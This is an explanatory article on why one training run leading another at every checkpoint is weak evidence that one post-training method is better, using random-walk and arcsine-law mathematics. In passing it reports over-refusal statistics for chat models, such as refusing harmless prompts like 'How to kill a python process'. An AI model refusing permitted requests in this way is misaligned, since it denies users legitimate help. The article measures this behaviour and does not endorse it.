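# Why one training run leading throughout proves little about which method is better

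## What is being compared when one training curve stays above another?

A large language model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, where it predicts the next word of vast amounts of text. In a shorter phase afterward, developers train it to follow instructions, solve problems and refuse dangerous requests. There are many procedures for this phase but little theory for choosing between them, so researchers compare them experimentally. They train one model with each procedure, test both models at intervals, and plot the scores against training steps. Training is expensive, so many comparisons use only one run per procedure. Even the same procedure, run twice, gives two different curves. When one curve stays above the other from start to finish, the result looks much more convincing than a single final score, but how convincing it should be depends on how far chance alone can separate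 two curves.

Suppose a team is choosing between two methods, A and B, for training a chat model to refuse harmful requests without turning away harmless ones. The team runs each method once from the same starting model, saving a copy every 100 steps until it has ten from each run. It scores every copy by the percentage of test prompts the copy handles properly. A's copy scores higher than B's at all ten saves.

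### Runs, checkpoints and gaps

A and B are *methods*. A method is a training procedure together with its data and settings, and a team can repeat it. Each execution of a method is a *run*, which yields one trained model. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, counts training that stopped and later resumed as a single run, because the resumed part continues from the saved model. The *seed* is the number that fixes a run's controlled randomness, such as the order in which training examples arrive. The same method produces a different model when the seed changes. A *checkpoint* is the model at one point during a run.

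A run's *learning curve* plots its score against training steps. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) calls this plot a training curve and uses "learning curve" for performance against the amount of training data, but notes that much of the neural-network literature uses "learning curve" for the plot against steps. The *gap* is the score of A's run minus that of B's run at the same checkpoint, and a *lead throughout* is a gap with the same sign at every checkpoint the team compares. In the example, the gap is zero before training, since both runs start from the same model, and positive at all ten checkpoints.

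### What the methods do, and what the score measures

*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book, divides training after pretraining into three categories. In one, *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate example answers. For safety work, these include refusals of harmful requests and, if the developers are careful, helpful replies to harmless ones.

*Preference training* uses comparisons between answers. In the version that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, people rank several answers to a prompt, a second model learns to predict their ranking, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the second model and trains the language model directly on triplets, which *WildTrace* (2026) describes as a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one.

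In *reinforcement learning with a checkable reward*, the model attempts a task, a program checks whether it succeeded, using a unit test or an exact match, and training makes successful attempts more likely. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, samples a group of answers to each question and rewards each answer according to how it compares with the rest of its group. Developers often use all three kinds of training on one model. For example, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examines the open OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 pipelines, which use them in the order given above.

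The score needs as much care as the method. A model's *refusal rate* is the share of prompts it declines to answer. It means little alone, because a model that refuses everything reaches 100%. Refusing a harmless prompt is *over-refusal*. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of "How to kill a python process", a routine programming question that contains the word "kill". *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and unsafe answers to harmful prompts. One of them, Airavata, refused about 41% of the harmless prompts in one benchmark but still gave unsafe answers to about 12% of the toxic ones. So A could be better than B at refusing harmful prompts at every checkpoint, yet always worse at answering harmless ones. The example avoids this problem by using a combined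 score, but published curves often show only one rate.

### Two models or two methods

The team's scores show that the model from its one run of A did better on this test than the one from its one run of B. To justify adopting A for future models, the team needs a different claim, which is that A would probably do better again in another pair of runs with new seeds.

Researchers have drawn this distinction repeatedly, using different terms. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, separated the artifact, meaning one particular trained model, from the procedure that made it. A large literature had drawn conclusions about the language model BERT from a handful of released copies, so they trained 25 new copies with different seeds to let others study the procedure. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, compare a single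 trained agent to one laboratory rat and the algorithm to the subspecies. Watching one rat in a maze isn't enough to describe its subspecies. After plotting their first learning curve, which looks good, they ask, "Perhaps we just got lucky?"

A significance test on the test items does not establish which method is better. In *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, Reimers and Gurevych (2018) compared a method with itself, keeping the code, settings and computer the same and changing only the random numbers. On seven text-labelling tasks, a standard test with a 5% threshold found a significant difference between the two resulting models in 11% to 34% of pairs, depending on the task. Reimers and Gurevych do not blame the test, which assesses whether one model would beat the other on more data of the same kind. Two models from the same method can differ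 in that way, so a significant difference between models does not show that one method is better.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) describe making this mistake themselves. Their project on fine-tuning models to reason in Greek had accumulated findings of the form "recipe A scored x, recipe B scored y, so B is worse". For each finding, they had assumed without ever checking that a second run of recipe A would score x again.

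Even a very careful experiment can have the same gap in its evidence. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) compared two models that differed by design only in their safety training: one learned to refuse, the other to give as much help as safety rules allow. The researchers scored four answers from each model to each of about 9,000 prompts, and human reviewers separately compared the two models on 2,000 prompts. The reviewers found the second model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the first in 30%. They rated 90% of the second model's answers safe, against 87% of the first's. This is ample evidence about these two models, but no number of prompts can show how much a third model, trained by one of the same methods with a new seed, would differ from them. A helpfulness difference that large may well survive a repeat. It would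 be rash to assume the same of the three-point difference in safety, and the paper itself treats the two models as matched there.

Single runs can also differ greatly. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) trained a Llama model with DPO twice, once from a file that listed harmless examples first and once from a file that listed harmful examples first. The first model refused 29.5% of harmless prompts and the second 74.8%. The authors do not conclude that putting harmful examples first causes over-refusal, because they had only one run of each and their training software reshuffled the data by default, so the models may not have been trained on the examples in file order.

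It is still common to run each method only once. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* states that every result in its main text comes from a single run with seed 0, and it reports two-seed experiments in an appendix. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) warn that someone who compares two reinforcement learning rewards with one run each can mistake seed variance for an effect of the reward.

### Where chance enters

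Chance gets into a learning curve in at least six places, four of them during training and two during testing.

A network trained from scratch starts with random weights. Fine-tuning starts from an existing model, so only the new weights a method adds, if any, can start differently between runs. Many teams use LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices whose random initial values differ from seed to seed.

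*Data order.* The model trains on small shuffled batches of examples, and each batch updates the weights left by the previous one. In Kirouane and Petrocheilos's fine-tuning, the seed controlled only these first two sources. The same holds for the reinforcement learning runs in *DAGent* (2026), a paper on research agents.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data by sampling answers at random, and the rewards on those answers change the model that samples the next batch. If one run happens to sample a correct solution to a hard problem in the first hour, it can learn from that solution before the other run has found one.

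GPUs, the processors used for training, may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and because they round as they go, the totals differ slightly. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) measured a difference of 0.003% in the output of a single operation. Setting a random seed doesn't control this variation. With the software library in that study, researchers could only turn it off entirely, which made training about 15% slower. These small differences grow during training. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that with everything else fixed, the weights of repeated GPU runs diverged within 100 steps. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes pairs of short training runs that differed only by a slight change to one starting weight. The finished networks in each pair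 disagreed on about 7% of their predictions.

A benchmark's test items are a sample of the questions its makers might have asked. Kirouane and Petrocheilos put the resulting error at ±3.4 percentage points for their test of 1,000 items. Papers usually report this error bar, which doesn't include variation from training.

*Sampling at evaluation.* Chat models normally draw each word at random from a list of likely ones, so the same checkpoint can refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. Always choosing the most likely word doesn't fully remove this variation. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites a study in which accuracy on a mathematics contest still varied by up to 9% across 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that even on one machine, a model's answer to one user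 can depend on which other requests the server processes alongside it.

Fixing one of these sources of randomness still leaves much of the variation between runs. *The FID Lottery* (2026) varied three sources one at a time in the training of image generators. Varying only the random noise in the training objective produced 77% of the full standard deviation between runs, varying only the initial weights produced 67%, and varying only the data order produced 51%. The sources overlap, and any one of them is enough to change a run's result. Giving methods A and B the same seed doesn't help much either. They may then see the data in the same order, but once their weights differ, the same batch updates those weights differently.

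### Ten wins out of ten

In the team's comparison, one run's lead at all ten checkpoints proves little about which method is better, even though ten wins in a row might seem less likely to be luck than one.

The objection comes with a calculation. Suppose the methods are equally good. Then at any one checkpoint A's run is as likely to be ahead as B's, leaving ties aside, so A leads there with probability 1/2. The probability that A leads at all ten is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. A lead throughout by B would have impressed the team just as much, so the figure doubles:

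2 × (1/2)^10 = 1/512 ≈ 0.2%.

That is about 25 times smaller than the 5% threshold most fields use for significance, so by this reasoning the team should adopt A without spending more money.

The probability of one half is correct for each comparison, but multiplying the ten probabilities is valid only if the comparisons are independent, as ten coin tosses are. These comparisons are not independent, because the model at step 700 is the model at step 600 with 100 more steps of training. If A's run is three points ahead at step 600, B's run must gain more than three points on it in those 100 steps to take the lead, and if the methods are equal, there is no particular reason to expect that.

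Most sources of chance carry over from one checkpoint to the next. The initial weights are set once, before the first step. The team also picks its test items once, so a set that happens to suit A's model at step 100 will probably suit it at step 1,000. Data order, sampled responses and rounding add new random effects between checkpoints, but the earlier effects remain in the weights. Only the sampling at evaluation starts afresh each time.

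The error becomes clear if the team saves a copy every 10 steps, so that the same two runs yield 100 checkpoints, and A leads at all of them. The formula now gives a probability of less than one in 10^29 that equal methods would produce such a lead, even though the team only saved files more often.

*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) runs three test episodes for each of ten seeds and averages the three scores before computing any uncertainty, because episodes that share a seed are not independent. The thirty scores therefore count as ten observations. By the same rule, ten checkpoints from one pair of runs count as one observation about the methods.

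When two methods are equally good, one run will therefore lead throughout more than 0.2% of the time. The frequency depends on how strongly each gap carries over into the next. The arcsine law describes the simplest case, in which the gap is a running total of independent random steps.

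## How often does one side of an even contest stay ahead?

Peter and Paul toss a fair coin repeatedly. Each head adds a point to Peter's lead and each tail subtracts one, so the lead is negative when Paul is ahead. Peter's lead is a running total of independent random steps, which mathematicians call a *random walk*. Earlier tosses don't affect the next toss, but the lead they produced carries over in full.

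### Games in which Peter never falls behind

Four tosses can come out in 16 equally likely ways. If a tie doesn't count as being behind, Peter never falls behind in six of them: HHHH, HHHT, HHTH, HHTT, HTHH and HTHT. Longer games have too many sequences to list, but we can count them with a trick called the reflection principle.

In a game of 2m tosses, let N(h) be the number of sequences in which Peter finishes h points ahead. In some of these he falls behind along the way, so at some moment he is exactly one point down. If we swap heads and tails in every toss after the first such moment, his rise of h + 1 points from −1 to h becomes a drop of h + 1 points, and he finishes at −(h + 2).

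Every sequence that finishes at −(h + 2) passes through −1 on the way, so the same swap turns it back into one that falls behind and then recovers to h. The two groups therefore match one to one. By symmetry, as many sequences finish h + 2 points behind as finish h + 2 points ahead, so N(h + 2) sequences fall behind before finishing at h. That leaves N(h) − N(h + 2) in which Peter finishes h points ahead without ever trailing. After an even number of tosses his lead must be even, so the total over all possible finishes is

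[N(0) − N(2)] + [N(2) − N(4)] + [N(4) − N(6)] + … = N(0).

Everything cancels except N(0), the number of sequences that finish level. These have m heads and m tails, and there are C(2m, m) of them, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Since 2m tosses can come out in 4^m ways,

P(Peter never falls behind in 2m tosses) = C(2m, m) / 4^m.

For four tosses this is 6/16, which agrees with the list. For 20 tosses it is 184,756 / 1,048,576, or 17.6%. Paul has the same chance, so one player or the other never trails in 35% of 20-toss games. *An Introduction to Probability Theory and Its Applications* (Feller, 1957), a standard textbook, derives most of its coin-tossing results from this one principle.

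### Steps of any size

Coin tosses all move the lead by one point, whereas the gap between two training runs might move by 0.3 points between one pair of checkpoints and by 4 points between the next. In the 1950s the mathematician Erik Sparre Andersen proved that the sizes make no difference. His result requires independent steps from a single distribution that is symmetric, meaning that a rise is as likely as a fall of the same size, and continuous, which rules out exact ties. The chance of being ahead at all of the first n points is then

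C(2n, n) / 4^n.

This probability is the same as for 2n coin tosses. *On the first positive position of a random walker* (2025) lists its first four values as 1/2, 3/8, 5/16 and 35/128. *Persistence and First-Passage Properties in Non-equilibrium Systems* (2013) stresses that these values hold exactly whether the steps follow a bell-shaped distribution, a uniform one, or even one with rare jumps far larger than all the other steps.

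Small cases help show why. Suppose two steps have sizes 1 and 4, and can come in either order, each with either sign. Of the eight equally likely arrangements, three keep the total above zero after each step: +1 +4, +4 +1 and +4 −1. Any other two unequal sizes also give three out of eight, because all that matters is which is larger. Three steps have 48 arrangements. With sizes 1, 2 and 4, the total stays positive in 15 of them, a chance of 5/16. Sizes 3, 4 and 5 also give 15, but the arrangements that work are different. The second set loses +5 −4 −3, whose counterpart +4 −2 −1 works in the first, but gains +4 +3 −5, whose counterpart +2 +1 −4 fails in the first.

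When comparing two runs, we double the chance that a given run leads throughout, because either run could lead. The table shows the chance that one of the two runs leads at all K checkpoints if the gap between them is an even random walk. The last column shows the chance if the K comparisons were independent.

| Checkpoints (K) | Even random walk | Independent comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 49% | 6% |
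| 10 | 35% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.0002% |
| 50 | 16% | about 2 in 10^15 |
| 100 | 11% | about 2 in 10^30 |

For the team's ten checkpoints, then, the chance is 35%, about 180 times the 0.2% that came from multiplying halves. If methods A and B were equally good, and if the gap between their runs behaved like a random walk, more than one such comparison in three would end with a lead throughout. (Whether real gaps do behave this way is a matter for the next section.)

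The probabilities in the random-walk column fall slowly as K grows. For large K they are close to 2/√(πK), so halving the chance takes four times as many checkpoints. The decline is slow largely because a run that gets ahead early tends to stay ahead. Under the same assumptions, a run that has led at the first five checkpoints has a 72% chance of leading at all of the next five. If those next five comparisons were independent, the chance would be only 3%.

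Two runs can tie, because a test score is a count of correct answers. Mounaix, Majumdar and Schehr (2020), in *Statistics of the Number of Records for Random Walks and Lévy Flights*, found that when every step is a whole multiple of some unit, the chance of staying ahead does depend on the distribution of the steps. In coin tossing, where ties are common, the chance that one player is strictly ahead after every one of ten tosses is 25%, while the chance that one player never trails is 49%. The tie-free figure of 35% lies between them. On a test with a thousand prompts, exact ties are rare enough that it hardly matters how the team counts them.

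### How the time ahead divides

A lead throughout is the extreme case of a more general pattern. Under Sparre Andersen's conditions, the chance that one particular side is ahead at exactly k of n points is

P(ahead at k of n points) = C(2k, k) × C(2n − 2k, n − k) / 4^n.

The simplest way to derive this formula is to find the probability that the walk peaks at point k. For that to happen, the walk must be lower at every earlier point. Seen backward from the peak, this is a walk of k steps that stays on one side of its start, which has probability C(2k, k) / 4^k. The walk must also be lower at each of the n − k later points, which has probability C(2n − 2k, n − k) / 4^(n − k). The two stretches share no steps, so the probabilities multiply to give the formula above. The derivation also needs a theorem, which *Arcsine Laws for Random Walks Generated from Random Permutations* (Fang, Gan and colleagues,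 2020) states in its review of the subject. For such walks, the number of points above zero has exactly the same distribution as the position of the peak.

For ten checkpoints, the formula gives these chances for A's run:

| Checkpoints at which A leads | Even random walk | Independent comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (or 0) | 17.6% each | 0.1% each |
| 9 (or 1) | 9.3% each | 1.0% each |
| 8 (or 2) | 7.4% each | 4.4% each |
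| 7 (or 3) | 6.5% each | 11.7% each |
| 6 (or 4) | 6.2% each | 20.5% each |
| 5 | 6.1% | 24.6% |

In a random walk, a split of five checkpoints each is the least likely result, and A is nearly three times as likely to lead at all ten as at exactly five. Most people expect equal methods to split the checkpoints about evenly, as in the last column.

As the number of points grows, the distribution settles into a fixed shape. The French mathematician Paul Lévy found it in 1939 for Brownian motion, the continuous-time counterpart of a random walk:

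P(share of time ahead is at most x) = (2/π) arcsin √x.

This is the *arcsine law*. Ackelsberg (2018), in *What is the Arcsine Law?*, derives it from the exact formula. For large k, C(2k, k) / 4^k is close to 1/√(πk). The chance of being ahead at k of n points is therefore close to 1 / (π√(k(n − k))), and adding up these chances for every share from 0 to x gives the arcsine. The distribution is U-shaped, with its lowest point at one half and steep rises toward 0 and 1.

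When x is 0.1, the formula gives 20.5% for each side, so in 41% of long even contests one side leads for at least nine-tenths of the time. The time in the lead is split between 40:60 and 60:40 in only 13%. Ackelsberg points out that one team leads at least 85% of the time in just over half of long, evenly matched games. Feller points out that in one out of ten, the split is 99.4% to 0.6% or more uneven.

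With only a few checkpoints, the exact formula is a better choice than the arcsine law. The exact chance that one side leads at eight or more of ten checkpoints is 68.5%, while the arcsine law gives 59%. *A Rate of Convergence for the Arcsine Law by Stein's Method* (Döbler, 2012) proves that the arcsine law's error shrinks at least as fast as one over the number of steps.

### The halfway leader

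The same formula gives the chance that, in a game of 2n tosses, Peter and Paul are level for the last time after toss 2k. There are C(2k, k) ways for the first 2k tosses to finish level. By a lemma in Feller's book, there are then C(2n − 2k, n − k) ways for the remaining tosses to produce no further tie. Multiplying these two counts and dividing by 4^n gives the formula.

Exchanging k and n − k leaves that product unchanged, so the last tie is as likely to come a tenth of the way through the game as nine-tenths, and as likely to fall in the first half as in the second. So in half of all games, however long, the lead never changes in the second half.

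The halfway leader therefore usually wins. Half the time there is no further tie, and whoever leads at halfway finishes ahead. The other half of the time the players draw level at some point, after which each is equally likely to finish ahead. The halfway leader's chance of winning is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2, or 75%. If the gap between two training runs is an even random walk and A's run is ahead at step 500 of 1,000, it will also be ahead at the end three times out of four, even though A is not the better method.

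Feller imagines many coin-tossing games, each lasting a year at one toss per second. In one game out of ten, the last tie comes within the first nine days and the same player leads for the remaining 356. Another of his examples, a year-long learning experiment that depends only on chance, is closer to training curves. In a group of 11 children, one would appear to lead, and another to lag, for all but one week of the year. An observer who didn't know how the experiment worked would almost certainly call the leading child the better learner.

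### Why the lead so seldom changes

A game that lasts 100 times as long has only about 10 times as many changes of lead. The chance of a tie after toss 2k is C(2k, k) / 4^k, or roughly 1/√(πk), so ties become rarer as the game goes on. Adding these chances over a game of n tosses gives an average of about √(2n/π) ties. The lead changes at about half of them, and after the rest the player who was ahead goes ahead again. A game of 100 tosses therefore has about seven ties on average and three or four changes of lead, and a game of 10,000 tosses has about 80 ties and 40 changes.

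The typical size of the lead, whether Peter is ahead or behind, grows in proportion to √n. In a longer game, the walk therefore typically gets farther from zero and spends a smaller share of its time close enough for one toss to change who leads.

Games with very few lead changes are also more common than the average suggests. Feller proved that zero is the most likely number of lead changes, whatever the length of the game. In 99 tosses, the chance of no change is 15.9%, of one change 15.3%, and of two 14.1%. In 10,000 tosses, about one game in six has ten changes or fewer.

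Training plots often show the best score so far instead of the current score, which should make lead changes even rarer. *Maxima of Two Random Walks*, by Ben-Naim, Krapivsky and Randon-Furling, compares the highest points that two independent walks reached. The average number of lead changes grew only with the logarithm of time, so making the walks ten times longer added about 0.7 lead changes on average.

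Futility Closet's *The Paradox of Goals* (2015) repeats the best-known example from Feller's book. If Peter and Paul toss a coin 20,000 times, Peter is 88 times more likely to lead throughout than each player is to lead for exactly 10,000 tosses. Both events are rare, at about 0.6% and 0.006%, because there are so many other possible splits. But most people would guess that the even split is the more likely of the two. Feller joked that a psychologist who studied the life histories of individual coins would classify most of them as "maladjusted", even though the coins are fair.

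Feller also checked experts' intuitions against a computer simulation of 10,000 tosses, in which the lead changed 78 times. Even trained statisticians had expected many more changes, although the chance of exceeding 78 is only about 12%. Read in reverse order, the same tosses form an equally valid game in which one player leads for 9,930 tosses and the lead changes eight times. That looks like the record of a biased coin, but about one fair game in ten is at least as lopsided.

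Researchers have drawn conclusions from this intuition for a long time. In 1876 Francis Galton analysed data that Charles Darwin had sent him, with 15 treated subjects and 15 controls. Galton sorted each group by size and compared largest with largest, second with second and so on. The treated subject was ahead in 13 of the 15 pairs, and Galton concluded that the treatment worked. If the pairs had been independent, a useless treatment would have done that well about 0.4% of the time. Sorting makes them dependent, however, because a group with a few large members tends to win several neighbouring pairs. Feller gives the correct figure as 3 in 16, or 19%. (The sorted comparison leads to a different law from the arcsine, one in which every number of wins from 0 to 15 is equally likely, but the mistake is the one in the team's calculation.)

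### Leads in 40,000 games

Coin tosses satisfy the assumptions by design, so a contest between people who are trying to win is a harder test. For *Safe leads and lead changes in competitive team sports*, Clauset, Kogan and Redner (2015) collected every scoring event from 40,747 games in college football and the main North American professional leagues for basketball, football and hockey. The data covered nine or ten seasons of each sport and included 1.3 million scoring events, most of them from basketball.

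The arcsine law fits basketball closely. A given team most often leads for almost none or almost all of a game, and least often for about half of it. The times of the last tie and the largest lead follow the same U-shaped curve, apart from bumps at the ends of quarters, when teams score faster. In a 2010 game that the researchers plot, Denver led Chicago for 2,601 of the 2,880 seconds and won by one point.

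A basketball score differs slightly from a random walk because the team that scores gives up the ball, so it has only a 36% chance of scoring next. A plain coin-tossing model predicts about 8 ties per game after the start, and allowing for the change of possession raises this to about 10, compared with an observed average of 9.4. Clauset and colleagues also found that the change of possession has almost no effect on when the last tie occurs.

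Their data include the share of games that were never tied after the opening 0–0, the equivalent of one training run leading throughout. The last column of this table shows the result of applying their formula for evenly matched teams to each sport's scoring figures. The formula is less accurate when there are few scores per game.

| Sport | Games | Scores per game | One side leads throughout | Formula for even teams |
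|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional basketball | 11,744 | 93.6 | 6.3% | 6% |
| Professional hockey | 11,763 | 5.4 | 36.1% | 34% |
| Professional football | 2,654 | 7.8 | 34.8% | 26% |
| College football | 14,586 | 8.5 | 42.8% | 28% |

Basketball and hockey come close to the prediction, but in football one side leads throughout more often than chance alone would explain. The times of the last tie and of the largest lead also depart from the arcsine law in football and hockey, partly because teams score slowly at the start of a game. Some smaller deviations remain unexplained. Clauset and colleagues found that small leads in college football were safer than their model predicted, and suggest this may be because college teams differ widely in strength. Such differences would also produce more unbroken leads, since a weaker side is less likely to catch up.

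Basketball teams also differ in strength. The researchers estimate that skill and chance influence the final margin of a typical professional game to a comparable degree. Yet when they added realistic differences in strength to the model, the predicted timing of the last tie barely changed. So neither a long-lasting lead nor a pattern of leads that matches the arcsine law proves whether the two sides are equal. The size of a lead is more informative. In their model for equal teams, a 10-point lead is 90% safe with about eight minutes left, but at half-time a lead must be 18 points to be that safe.

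## Do the gaps between training curves behave like a random walk?

Some of the numbers that researchers plot during training are running totals, like a basketball score. In reinforcement learning, *total reward* adds up what a run has earned so far, and *total regret* adds up what it has lost by not making the best possible choices. Suppose two equally good agents have stopped learning, and each works through its own random series of tasks. On each task, the agents are equally likely to come out ahead by any given amount. The difference between their totals is then an even random walk, and the arcsine law applies directly.

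While the agents are still learning, leads in total reward last even longer. A run whose current performance is ahead by luck will probably stay ahead for a while, and its total reward will grow faster during that time. If the gap in current performance is itself a random walk, the chance that one run leads in total reward at all K checkpoints falls only as K^(−1/4), compared with K^(−1/2) for an ordinary random walk. Having 100 times as many checkpoints would cut the chance by a factor of about 3 instead of 10.

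The team measures accuracy and refusal rate afresh at each test, so the result for A's model at step 700 isn't added to the one from step 600. An earlier gap carries over only because the weights do, and it may not carry over in full. No published study appears to have fitted the arcsine law to gaps between training curves. The random walk is only a model for these scores, and repeated runs are needed to check how well it fits.

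### What smoothing does to a lead

Plotting can turn such a score back into a running total. Suppose the team plots each run's average score so far. This average is the total divided by the number of checkpoints, so A leads on the average exactly when it leads on the total. If the methods are equal and the ten gaps are independent, one run or the other leads throughout 0.2% of the time on the raw curves and 35% of the time on the averaged curves.

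Researchers more often use an exponential moving average, in which each plotted point mixes the newest score with the previous plotted point. The effect of old luck fades at a rate that depends on the mixture. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) smoothed one set of loss curves so that a score's weight halved after every 1% of training. This would hardly matter at ten evenly spaced checkpoints, because a score keeps only a thousandth of its weight from one checkpoint to the next. But on a plot with thousands of points, neighbouring points share nearly all their luck, and a long stretch without a crossing may reflect only a few independent comparisons.

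### The five parts of a gap

At any checkpoint, the gap between A's run and B's run is a sum:

gap = real difference + run offset + drifting noise + checkpoint noise + test-item error.

| Part | Example of a cause | Do more checkpoints average it away? |
|---|---|---|
| Real difference | A's method teaches refusals better | No, and the team wants to keep it |
| Run offset | Lucky initial weights | No |
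| Drifting noise | Data order, sampled answers | Only partly |
| Checkpoint noise | Random word choice during testing | Yes |
| Test-item error | Prompts that happen to suit A's model | Mostly not |

The *real difference* is the gap that would remain if the team averaged over endless runs of each method and endless test prompts. It can change during training, and can even change sign if one method learns faster at first but the other finishes higher.

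The *run offset* is the effect of luck that persists through the whole run. If A's run has a two-point offset, those two points remain in the average whether it covers ten checkpoints or a thousand.

*Drifting noise* is random variation that accumulates over training. If it is a random walk that reaches variance V at the final checkpoint, its average over ten evenly spaced checkpoints has variance 0.385V. Averaging over a thousand checkpoints only reduces this to 0.334V, and no number of checkpoints brings it below V/3.

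*Checkpoint noise* is new each time, so its variance in the average is divided by the number of checkpoints. (Some researchers use its size to estimate how much results vary between seeds, which is a separate question.)

*Test-item error* comes from using the same prompts at every checkpoint. Some prompts may favour every model that method A produces, an error that only new prompts, not new seeds, would remove. Others may favour only the model from this run. As long as that model keeps giving the same answers, the resulting error looks like a run offset on the plot.

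### Three ways for equal methods to produce a lead

If the methods are equally good, the chance that one run leads throughout depends on which kind of luck dominates. If it is drifting noise that carries over in full from one checkpoint to the next, the gap is a random walk, and the chance is the 35% derived earlier for ten checkpoints.

Suppose instead that the gap consists of a run offset, drawn once, plus independent checkpoint noise, and that both have the same bell-shaped distribution centred on zero. A leads at all K checkpoints if the offset is large enough to outweigh the noise every time. In symbols, the offset O must be greater than each of −e₁, −e₂, …, −e_K, where e₁ to e_K are the noise values. Because the distribution is symmetric, flipping the signs of the noise changes nothing, so O and the K flipped values are K + 1 independent draws from one distribution. Each is equally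 likely to be the largest, which gives O a chance of 1/(K + 1). Since B could lead throughout just as easily,

P(one run leads at all K checkpoints) = 2/(K + 1).

For ten checkpoints this is 18%, about half the random-walk figure but 93 times the figure for independent comparisons.

A larger offset makes unbroken leads more common. Let its variance be r² times the noise variance. Over K checkpoints, the largest noise value is typically about √(2 ln K) standard deviations of the noise, or √(2 ln K)/r standard deviations of the offset. A normally distributed offset exceeds this, giving an unbroken lead, with probability roughly K^(−1/r²). When r² is 2, this probability falls with K at about the same rate as in a random walk. When r² is above 2, it falls more slowly, so with enough checkpoints the offset produces more unbroken leads than a random walk does.

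A lead gained by luck can also shrink. Suppose that between checkpoints the gap loses a fraction α of its size and gains some new noise. The gap then follows an autoregressive process, which keeps pulling it back towards zero. In the last column of the table, α is one half, so half of each gap carries over to the next checkpoint.

| Checkpoints (K) | Random walk | Offset, same variance as noise | Offset, 4 times the variance | Fading luck, half carries over |
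|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 49% | 33% | 58% | 22% |
| 10 | 35% | 18% | 46% | 3.5% |
| 20 | 25% | 9.5% | 37% | 0.09% |
| 100 | 11% | 2.0% | 22% | less than 1 in 10^15 |

If one run leads at all 20 checkpoints, the team can safely reject the idea that the gap is only luck that fades this fast. It can't reject a run offset, which is noise that doesn't fade and also has nothing to do with the methods.

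Luck that fades slowly is harder to rule out. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) calculate that a process that starts at zero, then loses a fraction α of its value and gains new random noise at each step, behaves like a random walk for about 1/(α(2 − α)) steps. If the gap loses 1% of its size between checkpoints, it behaves like a random walk for about 50 checkpoints, so a team with ten would see no difference between the two.

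### What the weights do, and what the scores do

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also compared the theory with real training. They recorded the weights of two image classifiers at many steps, found the main directions in which each set of weights moved, and measured how much of the movement was in each direction. In a random walk in very many dimensions, about 60% of the variance is in one direction and about 80% is in the top two combined. The path of ResNet-50, a network with about 25 million weights, resembled a random walk with a strong drift. The path of a much simpler linear classifier was more like that of the process that keeps pulling back towards a centre.

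The study doesn't establish that the gap between two large networks' scores is also a random walk, because it followed one run at a time and looked at weights rather than scores. The mathematics in the same paper shows that in a space with millions of dimensions, a process that pulls each weight back towards its centre almost never brings all of them back at once, so the network as a whole stays away from the centre. But a score is a single number, so two networks can remain far apart in their weights while their scores cross repeatedly.

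Repeated runs give more direct evidence. *The FID Lottery* followed image generators trained with different seeds for up to two million steps, using a standard image-quality score. The spread between seeds stayed at 1–2% of the average score at every checkpoint, but the order of the seeds changed. Until about one million steps, halfway through training, their ranking at a given step only weakly predicted the final ranking.

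The spread between runs stayed steady while their order slowly changed. This looks most like luck that fades over hundreds of thousands of steps, though none of the simple models fits on its own. With a fixed offset, the early ranking would have predicted the final one. In a random walk that starts from zero, the spread would have kept growing relative to the noise.

Differences between seeds are large, so how often one run leads throughout depends heavily on whether they persist. In one set of 25 networks, retraining moved the score 3.2 times as much as drawing new images from the same network. If each seed shifted the score by a fixed amount throughout training, and image sampling were the only other noise, one of two runs of the same method would lead at all ten checkpoints 64% of the time. The order of the seeds does change during training, so the true figure must be lower, but these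 runs don't show how much lower.

In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained an image classifier with 500 seeds. Average accuracy stopped rising after 25 passes through the data, but the spread between seeds didn't narrow, and Picard inferred that some seeds are intrinsically better than others. A constant spread can't establish that, because the spread could stay just as wide if the seeds' ranking kept changing.

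### Forks and late starters

Sometimes a seed affects the route training takes as well as the score. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained small networks 40 times on each of several tasks. They summarised the weights at every checkpoint with 14 statistics, such as their average size, and fitted a model that sorted the checkpoints into a few stages. They used these stages to map the routes that training could take.

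On modular addition, the runs split early onto different routes, and some learned the task thousands of passes through the data before others. On a standard image-classification task, all 40 runs took the same route. This difference came more from the training setup than from the task. When the researchers removed two stabilising components from the image classifier, its runs also split. Twelve of the 40 took a slow route and needed about 7,300 steps on average to reach 40% accuracy, compared with about 3,500 for runs on the fast route. When the researchers added a stabilising component to the modular-addition network and changed its training settings, all its runs took the same route.

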